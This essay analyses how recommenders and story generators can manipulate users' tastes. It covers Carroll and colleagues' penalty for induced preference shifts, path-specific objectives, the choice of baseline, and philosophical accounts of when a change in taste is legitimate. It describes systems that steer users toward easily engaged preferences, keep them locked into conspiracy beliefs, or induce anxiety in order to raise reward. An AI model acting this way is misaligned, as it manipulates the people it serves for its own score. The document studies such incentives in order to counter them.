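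2. The developer simulates people under the new policy. The policy offers a selection, the network draws a pick, both join the history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected taste at each step.
3. The developer simulates the same people under a "safe" policy, whose effects on taste seem acceptable.
4. Training rewards the new policy for picks that also score well under the tastes from step 3.

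People in the logs have already used an earlier recommender, so step 3 should not start from their latest taste. A second network estimates each person's initial taste from their later picks, and a third predicts forwards from that estimate. This would help a developer launching a second story generator for readers already influenced by the first, but the estimate can't go back further than the logs.

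### The penalty

The penalty compares the taste people develop under the policy $\pi$ with the taste they would have developed under the safe one:

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

$D$ is large when people's picks suit their new taste much better than the taste they would otherwise have had. It can be zero when taste has moved a long way, and it can be negative, although Carroll and colleagues call it a distance. In their experiments, tastes and works are directions on a circle. If a reader's taste turns by 60 degrees, a work halfway between the old direction and the new one suits both equally well, so choosing it adds nothing to $D$.

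Write $r(u)$ for the total score of people's picks under taste $u$. The full objective subtracts one penalty relative to initial taste, $u_0$, and another relative to the taste people would have under a random recommender, $u^{\text{rnd}}$. Collecting the terms gives

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r(u^{\pi})+\nu_1\,r(u_0)+\nu_2\,r(u^{\text{rnd}})$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the weights on the two penalties. The experiments weight the three scores equally, which amounts to setting both at one-third. (One of the paper's printed algorithms adds $D$ to the reward where the text subtracts it. Code that copied the algorithm would pay the system for changing people.)

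A third of the reward therefore still comes from a taste that the system can change, so the system can gain by changing it. If the two weights add up to 1, present taste no longer affects the reward, and the readers are no longer the judges. If they add up to more than 1, the system loses reward for pleasing its present audience.

### Initial taste and natural shifts

Using initial taste as the safe baseline gives the same initial reward as before, and Carroll and colleagues call it a very crude proposal. Their second baseline allows for natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the shifts people would undergo if they knew and could take in everything on offer, without a recommender narrowing the selection. Since no such people exist, the researchers instead use a recommender that picks at random, which gives each person a fair sample of the whole catalogue.

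The random recommender influences people even though it has no aims. For example, someone who reads at random from a catalogue with many vampire romances will read many of them. Few people choose books at random, so this baseline describes a reader with no recommender and no reading habits of their own.

### What happened in the simulation

The simulated people started with tastes near 130 degrees on the circle. Their tastes changed according to an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, while still giving their present taste 90% of the weight. People near 270 degrees picked most consistently, which made them the easiest to engage. Tastes were also drawn, more weakly, towards 80 degrees, and most people drifted that way under the random recommender. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved them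 to 270 degrees instead. A work that perfectly suits someone at 270 degrees scores 1 with them, but −0.77 with someone at 130 degrees and −0.98 with someone at 80.

The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, and the researchers used 7,500 of them to train the user model. But the main results don't depend on that model, because the researchers trained the recommenders in those results directly on the simulated people. The table shows averages over 1,000 trajectories.

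| Score of people's picks | Unpenalised, one step ahead | Unpenalised, long-term | Penalised, one step ahead | Penalised, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under present taste (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

For the long-term recommender, the penalty cut engagement by 30% and greatly raised the other two scores. The rise in the sum is weak evidence that people were better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise exactly that sum. The fall in engagement is more informative because it shows how much was given up for the protection.

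The penalised long-term recommender also shows a mild form of lock-in, because it kept recommending for people's initial taste after their taste had changed. Their picks scored 6.21 under their initial taste but 5.28 under the taste they actually had. The penalty relative to initial taste was therefore −0.93, which made it a small bonus.

For the recommender that looked only one step ahead, the penalty raised all three scores, including engagement. That recommender did not optimise for its ten-step total, so the penalty could improve the total by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary.

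### What the learned model got wrong

A real developer would have to train on the learned model of users and also judge the result with it. Carroll and colleagues tried this with the long-term recommenders, then checked the learned model's estimates against the simulated people themselves.

| Trained on the learned model | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | 15.15 | 15.52 |

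The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it gave the unpenalised one more than twice its true score. Most of the error was in natural shifts, where the model estimated +1.48 and the true value was −1.83. It estimated the penalty relative to natural shifts at 5.01 when the true value was 8.23, so a developer would have underestimated the harm by about 40%.

The likely reason is that the unpenalised recommender pushed people into tastes that were rare in the logs. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a paper on chatbots for mental health, argues more generally that developers must validate simulated users when a system behaves unlike the systems in the training data. This is a weakness in the penalty, because the estimate is least accurate for the systems that change people most.

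The logs were also unusually helpful. Half came from a recommender that showed the full range of works four-fifths of the time, which is close to the random baseline. A commercial platform would have to create such data on purpose. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, so a penalty could have less benefit elsewhere.

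### Evidence from real people

A limited search found no test of this penalty on real users, though one may exist. Such tests are hard to run. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that field studies of recommenders face restrictive platform policies, short observation periods and limited scale, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation.

The closest experiment, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo's *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), followed 110 people from southern Europe who mostly didn't know or like electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks, followed by four weeks without mixes. The researchers randomly assigned each person either highly varied or fairly uniform mixes. Questionnaires before, during and after the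 mixes suggested that varied recommendations made people more open to the genre and that the listening weakened both favourable and unfavourable preconceptions.

Everyone heard electronic music, so the experiment compares two kinds of exposure and can't show what would have happened with none. It does suggest that researchers can track a change in taste with repeated questionnaires. It also shows a possible drawback of a penalty. If the penalty measured change from initial taste, it would count the listeners' new openness against the recommender even if they were delighted with it. A penalty measured from a natural baseline would probably do the same, since few of these people seemed likely to take up electronic music unprompted.

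Logs alone can make people's tastes appear to have changed when they haven't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign had lasting effects on engagement. The evidence suggested that these effects arose because the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and altered their feeds. A model fitted only to clicks could wrongly attribute the effects of the altered feeds to a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues' method avoids the crudest form of this error because it also records what the system offered.

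Simulated users have become more elaborate since 2022. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes one that could infer, for instance, that a reader likes original worldbuilding in fantasy. When the researchers edited a user's history, the predicted engagement changed accordingly. A recommender trained on the simulator earned the highest total score over ten turns, but that score was calculated by the simulator itself, which the paper calls a useful proxy, not an oracle.

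*SimUSER* (2025) used 50 language-model agents as film viewers. When a recommender offered them only action and horror, they tended to rate films in those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The agents may have been reproducing the familiar idea that people grow to like what they see often. If so, they would be a poor guide to when real readers tire of something.

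### Natural-shift and constrained objectives

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues restated the natural baseline in their dynamic-reward model. *Natural-shift reward* scores each step by the conditions the person would have been in if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Natural-shift reward can release someone from lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when scoring starts. Under initial reward, the best policy keeps him one permanently. But if the system did nothing, he would return to his ordinary self at the next step, so natural-shift reward uses converted Bob's preferences to score only the first step. The best policy is then to show him one more conspiracy theory, for 100 points, and stop.

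Natural-shift reward doesn't help Derek, whose ambition to be a poet would have lasted if the system had left him alone. His natural taste is the same as his initial taste, so the best policy still pushes him into a life he dislikes. For the same reason, the best policy still serves clickbait to the news reader and makes Charlie anxious about dehydration. The system can't change the taste used to score it, but it can still influence people to raise its score.

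The *constrained* objective forbids influence outright. It maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

That condition rules out any policy that changes people, so real-time reward can't favour changing them. But it leaves few policies to choose from. In all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, inaction is best under the constrained objective, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction in the news feed. This protects Bob, Derek and Charlie, but it also leaves Diana sedentary. The condition has no tolerance, so a policy that slightly raised the chance of one reader coming to like sonnets would break it.

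The constraint may leave a story generator a little more freedom. Suppose taste moves towards the average features of what people read, as in the model by Wei and colleagues. Taste then changes as it would have without the generator only if the generator's stories have the same average features as the reading they replace. If half of that reading would have been ornate, half of the generator's stories must be ornate too, though it can still try to write good ones of both kinds. A developer who wanted more adventurous stories would have to permit some influence on taste and decide how much.

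### Cutting the path through taste

An objective can also remove the system's reason to change taste without requiring taste to follow a particular course. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary parts and *delicate* ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it through deliberate manipulation. Readers' taste seems to meet both conditions.

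Their *path-specific objective* scores an action $a$ by

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward the system would get if it took action $a$ and then followed $\pi$, while the delicate part $Z$ developed as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. No causal path in this calculation leads from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the system gains nothing by changing $Z$.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A shortcut earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as though the person will stay on the shortcut, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in anyway, it takes the shortcut and has no motive to rescue them.

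The 2022 penalty scores people's picks by the safe taste, but people still make those picks with their actual taste. A system can therefore raise its score by steering readers towards the baseline, so that they pick what the baseline favours. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to steer readers in any direction, because its imagined readers also *pick* according to their default taste.

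Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. A developer who can't do that can write down a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or hold it at its present value on the assumption that it would change little. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though simulating a trusted policy slowed it marginally more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

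The drift slowed but didn't stop, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many sides. Taste in fiction has also withstood a lot of advertising, but readers get used to things, so a developer couldn't assume it is stable.

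Experiments alone can't measure the path-specific effect beyond a single step either. A developer would need to know which stories someone would request after reading a hundred ornate ones if reading them hadn't changed that person's taste. The developer can't observe such a reader, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### What a story generator would need

A developer needs a measure of taste to use any of these methods. The circle in the 2022 simulation had 36 directions, but a reader's taste in fiction includes views on dialogue, endings, pace, subject matter and much else. Readers' choices among the platform's own stories reveal only part of their taste, because someone offered only ornate prose can't show how much they would enjoy plain prose. The developer could ask readers to compare a fixed set of varied stories every few months, much as Porcaro and colleagues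 repeated their questionnaire.

The developer also needs a choice model, since different tastes can produce the same picks. Suppose readers choose ornate stories 30% of the time and then start choosing half as carefully, so that $\beta$ is halved. They will now choose ornate stories about 40% of the time, though their taste hasn't changed. A developer who assumed a constant $\beta$ would mistake this for a 0.42-point shift in taste and penalise the generator. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates still worked with a moderately wrong choice model, and that a worse model predicted picks less well, so poor predictions give the developer some warning. Their simulated people always had to pick something, but real readers can close the app, so the model needs to include that option.

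Changes in taste are harder to predict for a generator than for a recommender. A recommender chooses from works that people have already reacted to, but a generator can invent kinds of story that are absent from the logs. If a developer trains the generator hard against a model of readers, it may produce stories whose effect on taste the model underestimates, just as it can produce stories that a reward model overrates. Simulation also requires generating many stories. If 1,000 simulated readers each read 200 stories generated for that reader alone, every test of a new version takes 200,000 stories.

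Then there is the baseline. Research on whether social media feeds amplify certain posts has the same problem, and Carroll and colleagues list the comparisons it has used: posts in reverse order of time, another recommender, random posts and no platform at all. For fiction, two candidates stand out:

- **A region without the generator.** The developer delays the launch in one country or city and measures taste there over the same months. This captures changes in fashion that no simulation would predict. But the two regions may have been heading in different directions already, and stories, habits and imitators travel between them.
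- **A human-made catalogue.** The developer simulates readers, or pays real ones, to read only stories by people. This is the nearest equivalent of the random recommender, and the developer controls exactly what the readers see. But somebody has to choose the catalogue, and, as with the reference data in the model by Wei and colleagues, that choice largely settles where "natural" taste ends up. A fixed catalogue also goes out of date, while a growing one gradually fills with human writing that imitates machines.

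One region can be a poor match for another, but its readers did choose their own books. A region is therefore the better first choice where a launch can be delayed, with the catalogue as a check on it.

### The price of a wrong baseline

In the running example, the share of readers who prefer ornate stories rises from 45% to 70%. Suppose it would have reached 52% without the generator. On the Bradley–Terry scale, fashion then accounts for 0.28 of the 1.05-point shift and the generator for the remaining 0.77.

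If the developer writes an ornate story instead of a plain one, the penalty is the present gap, 0.85, minus the gap in the baseline. The table gives this penalty for several baselines. The last column shows how much more reward an ornate story gets than a plain one when the developer applies a single penalty with a weight of one-half.

| Baseline | Prefer ornate in baseline | Charge | Ornate story's lead after penalty |
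|---|---|---|---|
| True natural shift | 52% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Initial taste | 45% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Region that picked up a fifth of the induced shift | 56% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Catalogue of spare, minimalist fiction | 30% | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Catalogue of lush, ornate fiction | 80% | −0.54 | 1.12 |

Measuring the change from initial taste penalises the generator for a change in fashion that it didn't cause. Measuring it against the leaky region leaves a fifth of the change the generator did cause unpenalised, and that share grows as its influence spreads.

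The catalogues cause larger errors. With the minimalist one, the penalty cancels the whole advantage of ornate stories, although a slight majority of readers would have preferred them even without the generator. With the ornate one, the penalty becomes negative, so it rewards the generator for writing still more of the ornate stories that have already pushed readers well past their natural taste.

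Ornate stories still lead by 0.46 points at this weight, even with the correct baseline, compared with 0.08 in natural taste. Half of the 0.77-point advantage that the generator created therefore remains. Raising the weight to 1 would remove the rest, but the reward would then depend entirely on the estimated baseline and not on readers' present judgements.

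## Telling legitimate cultural change from induced change

A developer with a perfect baseline would know exactly how much the generator changed people's tastes, but not whether the change was bad for anyone. New kinds of art have often changed the people who encountered them, and some were glad of it.

### Two audiences that changed their minds

William Wordsworth and Samuel Taylor Coleridge published *Lyrical Ballads* in 1798. Many of the poems described poor country people in something close to ordinary speech, and critics accustomed to elaborate poetic language found them childish. Francis Jeffrey, one of the most influential, began his 1814 review of Wordsworth's *The Excursion* with the words "This will never do". A year later, Wordsworth wrote that every great and original author has the task of "creating the taste by which he is to be enjoyed". He largely succeeded. The philosopher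 John Stuart Mill picked up the poems out of curiosity in 1828, during a long depression, and found them "a medicine for my state of mind". In 1843 Wordsworth became Poet Laureate.

In his preface to the 1800 edition, Wordsworth also complained of a change for the worse, a "degrading thirst after outrageous stimulation" that popular novels and plays were catering to. A generator could create such a thirst by ending every chapter with a shock. Readers might find this crude at first, but a year later they might find chapters without a shock dull.

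Suppose that in both cases 30% of readers prefer the new style before exposure and 70% prefer it afterwards, and that neither change would have happened otherwise. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the new style's score minus the old one's rises from −0.85 to +0.85.

| Standard of judgement | Wordsworth's plain poems | The generator's shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Present audience | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Pre-exposure preferences or a frozen reward model | −0.85 | −0.85 |
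| Unexposed raters | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Full penalty for the induced shift | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Expert panel | Against if Jeffrey chooses, for if Coleridge does | Probably against |

Only the expert panel can tell the two cases apart, and only if it has the right experts. Unexposed raters would eventually come to like Wordsworth's style as other poets took it up, but they would also come to like the shocks once other writers copied them.

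The table simplifies the history. Many of Wordsworth's later admirers had never mocked him, because they were too young to have read the early reviews.

### What the scores leave out

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula can give the right answer for both Bob, the would-be conspiracy theorist, and Diana, the tired woman on the couch, because their scores are identical. Suppose a system meets each of them half the time, and should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and the rules for how people change must treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

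One objection is that the description of each case left out something important that a better description would include. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on these omissions. They answer that developers will rarely manage to collect everything relevant, and that two situations that call for opposite responses could easily produce similar scores.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to preference rankings. A ranking can show that someone puts career above relationships, but not whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They want developers to use "thick models of value", which would also represent why people care about something and whether they would endorse a change on reflection. They admit this work is still mostly theoretical.

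A reward model trained on pairs of stories has the same gap, since each label records which story a reader chose but not why. Asking readers for their reasons would help, but their answers may be unreliable. When Keswani and colleagues asked people how they had decided which patient should get a kidney, their explanations did not always match the rules that seemed to fit their choices.

### Who directed the change

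Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. An AI system should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. The second requirement is a problem for any developer who freezes an anchor. A reward model fitted to the taste of 1798 and never updated would have held back Wordsworth's style indefinitely, resulting in lock-in across a whole literature.

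For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it comes about, whether or not the new values are better. It depends mostly on how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. The third becomes obsessed because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about jazz, and Ammann finds that case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

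Mill resembles the concert-goer, and the generator's readers resemble the person with the recommender. A developer could give those readers more control by telling them that the generator adapts its endings to their reactions and letting them turn the shocks off. The developer has to offer this setting early, because a reader who discovers it after a year may try one quiet chapter, find it dull and switch the shocks back on.

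Hardly anyone forms their own taste from the start, because parents, schools and friends shape it first. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, notes that many liberal philosophers therefore ask only that people endorse their aims when they reflect on them and on how they acquired them. But readers who have come to love shocks might sincerely endorse that taste.

Pettigrew thinks who does the shaping matters more. He worries about governments that steer people into new aims, and he extends this worry to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. The shaper's power separates the two cases better than anything in the table. Wordsworth was one poet among many, and his readers could find hostile reviews of him in the same shops. A platform that supplies most of what someone reads has much more power over their taste, so it needs a stronger justification for an equal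 change.

### Asking the earlier and the later reader

Pettigrew's own subject is the *nudge*, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves all the options open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later objected that some choices change the values people judge by. Someone who doesn't want children may adopt after a nudge and be delighted, but only because parenthood changed what they cared about.

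It seems natural to ask people both before and after, but Pettigrew shows that even this can fail. In his example, someone considering adoption values the two possible lives like this:

| When the person judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

The person prefers parenthood at every point, but adopting leaves them with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they value at 120.

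Pettigrew's solution is to value each life by a weighted average of the scores that its owner gives it at different times. If the person gives three-quarters of the weight to their present self and a quarter to their future self, life as a parent is worth

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 128+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 12=99$$

The child-free life is worth 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. A nudge is legitimate only if its outcome scores higher than the alternative under both the weights the person uses before the nudge and the weights they use after it.

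Bob's and Diana's cases have identical scores, but the weights can separate them. In both cases, the earlier self scores the influenced life at −100, and the influenced later self scores it at +100. If the system leaves the person alone, their values stay the same and their life scores 10 at both times. If the later self gets a share $w$ of the weight, the influenced life is worth $-100+200w$, which is better than 10 only when $w$ is above 0.55. Diana might well give that much weight to the energetic person she hopes to become. Bob would probably give a conspiracy theorist very little, and Pettigrew lets people give no weight at all to a self whose values they find abhorrent. The test can therefore separate the two cases only because people supply the missing judgement when they set the weights.

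Readers have rarely set such weights. In that case, Pettigrew would permit a nudge only on strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour it, and he concedes that this evidence is hard to get. A developer could ask new readers how much it should count now if they came to enjoy stories like this one later. The scores would also have to be on the same scale at both dates, which pairwise choices don't provide.

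Approval after the fact has its own bias. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a woman deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that the book will disappoint her and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and regret not writing it.

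Good reading can make an audience harder to please. Someone who learns from Wordsworth to notice padding, for example, may enjoy most other poems less. Someone who learns to want a shock in every chapter is easy to satisfy, so a developer who asks only whether readers are happier now will tend to approve of changes that lowered their standards.

### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

Paul's best-known argument is a reason to doubt the earlier self's score. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she argues that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Someone who hasn't had such an experience can't know how much they would value it, so they can't rationally compare it with the alternatives in the usual way. Pettigrew's book discusses this as the "utility ignorance" objection.

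If Paul is right, the −0.85 in the table is less authoritative than it looks. A newcomer's vote on one Wordsworth poem fairly records how that poem struck a newcomer, but a developer can't learn from it what it would be like to have known the poems for years, as Mill eventually did. The shocks raise the same problem, because nobody can tell in advance how dull an ordinary chapter will come to seem. People who have been through the change could describe it, but their taste has already changed.

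Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like. This suits art quite well. A platform could openly offer curious readers a new style as an experiment, for a limited number of stories. Unlike a parent, a reader can stop, although their old taste may not come back.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids weights altogether. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person thinks it at least as good as doing nothing:

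$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected under the policy when a person in condition $\theta$ scores every step:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

$\Theta$ contains every condition that some policy could put the person in. When several policies pass, Carroll and colleagues choose one such that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest.

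Doing nothing always passes, because it is exactly as good as itself. Often nothing else does. If a system shows Bob $k$ conspiracy theories over $H$ steps, ordinary Bob scores the result at

$$10(H-k)-100k=10H-110k$$

Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at $10H$, so a single conspiracy theory is enough to fail the test. Converted Bob would gain 200 points from each one, but that can't outweigh ordinary Bob's objection.

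The more a story generator could change its readers, the less this test allows it to do. Suppose that by writing badly for a year it could make some readers hate all machine-written fiction. Their possible future taste belongs to $\Theta$ even if the generator never writes badly, so it counts against every story the generator might write. If every taste in a whole readership had a veto, Jeffrey's dislike of Wordsworth's poems would have been enough to prevent their publication.

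Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that a change is harmless either. Charlie's assistant makes him anxious about dehydration so that he drinks two units of water a day instead of one. Carroll and colleagues list this as the policy their criterion selects, and mark its acceptability as hard to assess. It passes because every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one. Anxious Charlie suffers from his anxiety, but the test never compares being anxious with being calm. It has him compare two amounts of water by his own anxious standard, so his suffering is the same on both sides and cancels out.

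People have preferences about their own preferences. Another character in Pettigrew's book, Giang, values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more than he does. Giang's present taste would count against a generator that gradually taught him to enjoy comic stories, although he would welcome the result. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explicitly represent such wishes.

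### Governing how taste forms

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make these wishes central. They argue that people's preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. People partly construct these preferences by interacting with the world, so AI systems will influence them whether or not anyone intends it. Kanwal and Tran criticise unambiguous desirability because in practice it would probably often recommend inaction. They argue that developers should govern the influence instead.

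They propose a system that maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, within five limits. The last column applies each limit to a story platform.

| Limit | Requirement | On a story platform |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Readers who want to read long novels don't lose the patience for them |
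| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't reject what happened | Readers are still content with the stories after a year |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline | Taste stays fairly close to that of people who read only human authors |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Nobody passes off an invented story as a memoir |
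| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | Readers keep meeting other styles |

Bounded influence has the most direct formula. It compares expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}$$

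Here $d$ measures distance, $B$ is the total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the maximum $\Delta$ allowed at any one step. This is less strict than the constrained objective, which would be violated if even one reader came to like sonnets.

The formula counts a lasting change against the budget again at every step. If a developer measures taste monthly and readers stay 0.77 points from the baseline, a budget of 10 runs out in the thirteenth month, even though taste moved only once. The second limit, as written, caps the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed, so even a change spread over ten years would eventually break it. And because the formula compares averages, a developer who applied it to a whole audience could miss a generator that made half the readers love shocks and the other half hate them.

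Two of the five limits can't distinguish Wordsworth from the shocks. Both audiences end up content, so both changes pass reflective endorsement, and changes of equal size use the same amount of the influence budget. Inner coherence might separate them. Kanwal and Tran worry about recommenders that serve fast, highly stimulating material until people lose interest in anything long. A reader of shocks could similarly regret no longer being able to sit through a quiet novel. Empowerment might separate them too, since someone who learns to like Wordsworth can usually still enjoy other poets.

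This is progress because a developer can investigate whether readers have lost their patience or their other pleasures. But someone must still decide how much lost patience is too much, how large the influence budget should be and which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and don't claim that their five limits are the only correct ones. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They suggest that the right comparison in education might be a human tutor. For fiction it might be a good librarian, who also changes what people like to read.

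### Who may update an anchor

If the developer alone makes these judgements, it decides whether its own changes to readers' taste were acceptable, and it profits when readers grow fond of whatever its generator writes most easily. Pettigrew's argument about power counts against this. Readers have a better claim to decide, but their changed taste is what is in dispute. Public regulation would be more independent, but Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly.

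These powers can be divided between the developer and a jury of readers. The developer could propose each update and publish the evidence for it, and the jury could accept or reject it. Jurors would be chosen by lot and include both regular users and unexposed readers. The jury would need a fixed term and timetable so that the developer couldn't wait for a favourable moment.

In the running example, fashion alone would have raised the share of readers who prefer ornate stories from 45% to 52%. The jury could let the anchor move that far, from −0.20 to +0.08, with little argument. It would need to justify allowing the other 0.77 points, which the generator caused.

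Inconsistent answers can't account for reversed majorities. Even at a rate of 20%, the top of the range in the kidney study, random slips would make a true share of 45% look like 47%. Such slips pull a share towards one half but never past it, so if a majority reverses in a large sample, something else has changed.

It is harder to establish what caused the reversal and whether readers stand by it. Keswani and colleagues count a change as legitimate if it comes from judgement that develops with exposure and reflection, and want developers to ignore changes that come from tiredness or wandering attention. With a generator, the exposure itself may have induced the change, so the jury has to look for evidence of reflection. It could ask whether regular readers still want ornate stories after being told how the generator influenced them, and whether they can explain what they have come to see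 in those stories.

A break from ornate stories would be more informative than a questionnaire. Volunteers could read only plain stories for two months, long enough that plain stories no longer seemed dull, and then choose freely. If most of them went back to ornate stories, the anchor should probably change to match, even though the generator caused the shift in taste. I think Wordsworth's admirers would have passed such a test, and some readers of the shocks might too. The jury would have to be willing to accept that result.

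### One anchor or several

All of this assumes a single anchor for everyone. Suppose the original 45% came from two equal groups, and that 70% of the first and 20% of the second preferred ornate stories. A generator trained hard on a single anchor writes plain stories for everybody, which suits 55% of readers. With an anchor for each group, it writes ornate stories for the first and plain stories for the second, which suits 75%.

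Separate anchors also let a new taste develop within a small public. Wordsworth had admirers long before most readers liked him. An anchor for those admirers would have let a generator keep writing for them while everyone else agreed with Jeffrey, and other readers could have tried the poems when they chose. A reader's deliberate move from one public to another also gives the developer better evidence of legitimate change than a slow drift in clicks.

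More publics require more raters. Five anchors, each with its own panel of 6,600 fresh raters, would use up 33,000 people per refresh, and a small public may soon run out of unexposed members. A developer must also decide how readers are assigned to publics. If software assigns them by predicted engagement, it can raise its score by moving people into whichever public is easiest to please, much as the recommender that Krueger and colleagues describe could gain by changing who its users were. Readers should therefore choose their own public, see what the other publics are reading and be free to leave.

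Some disagreements shouldn't be handled this way. Edelman and colleagues complain that preference rankings make a dispute over harmful speech look like a difference in taste, when both sides have reasons they could debate. People who love ornate prose and people who love plain prose can each keep their own standard without either side having to win. But if one public enjoys stories that make a hated minority look contemptible, people in that minority have to live with the results, whichever anchor they chose for themselves.
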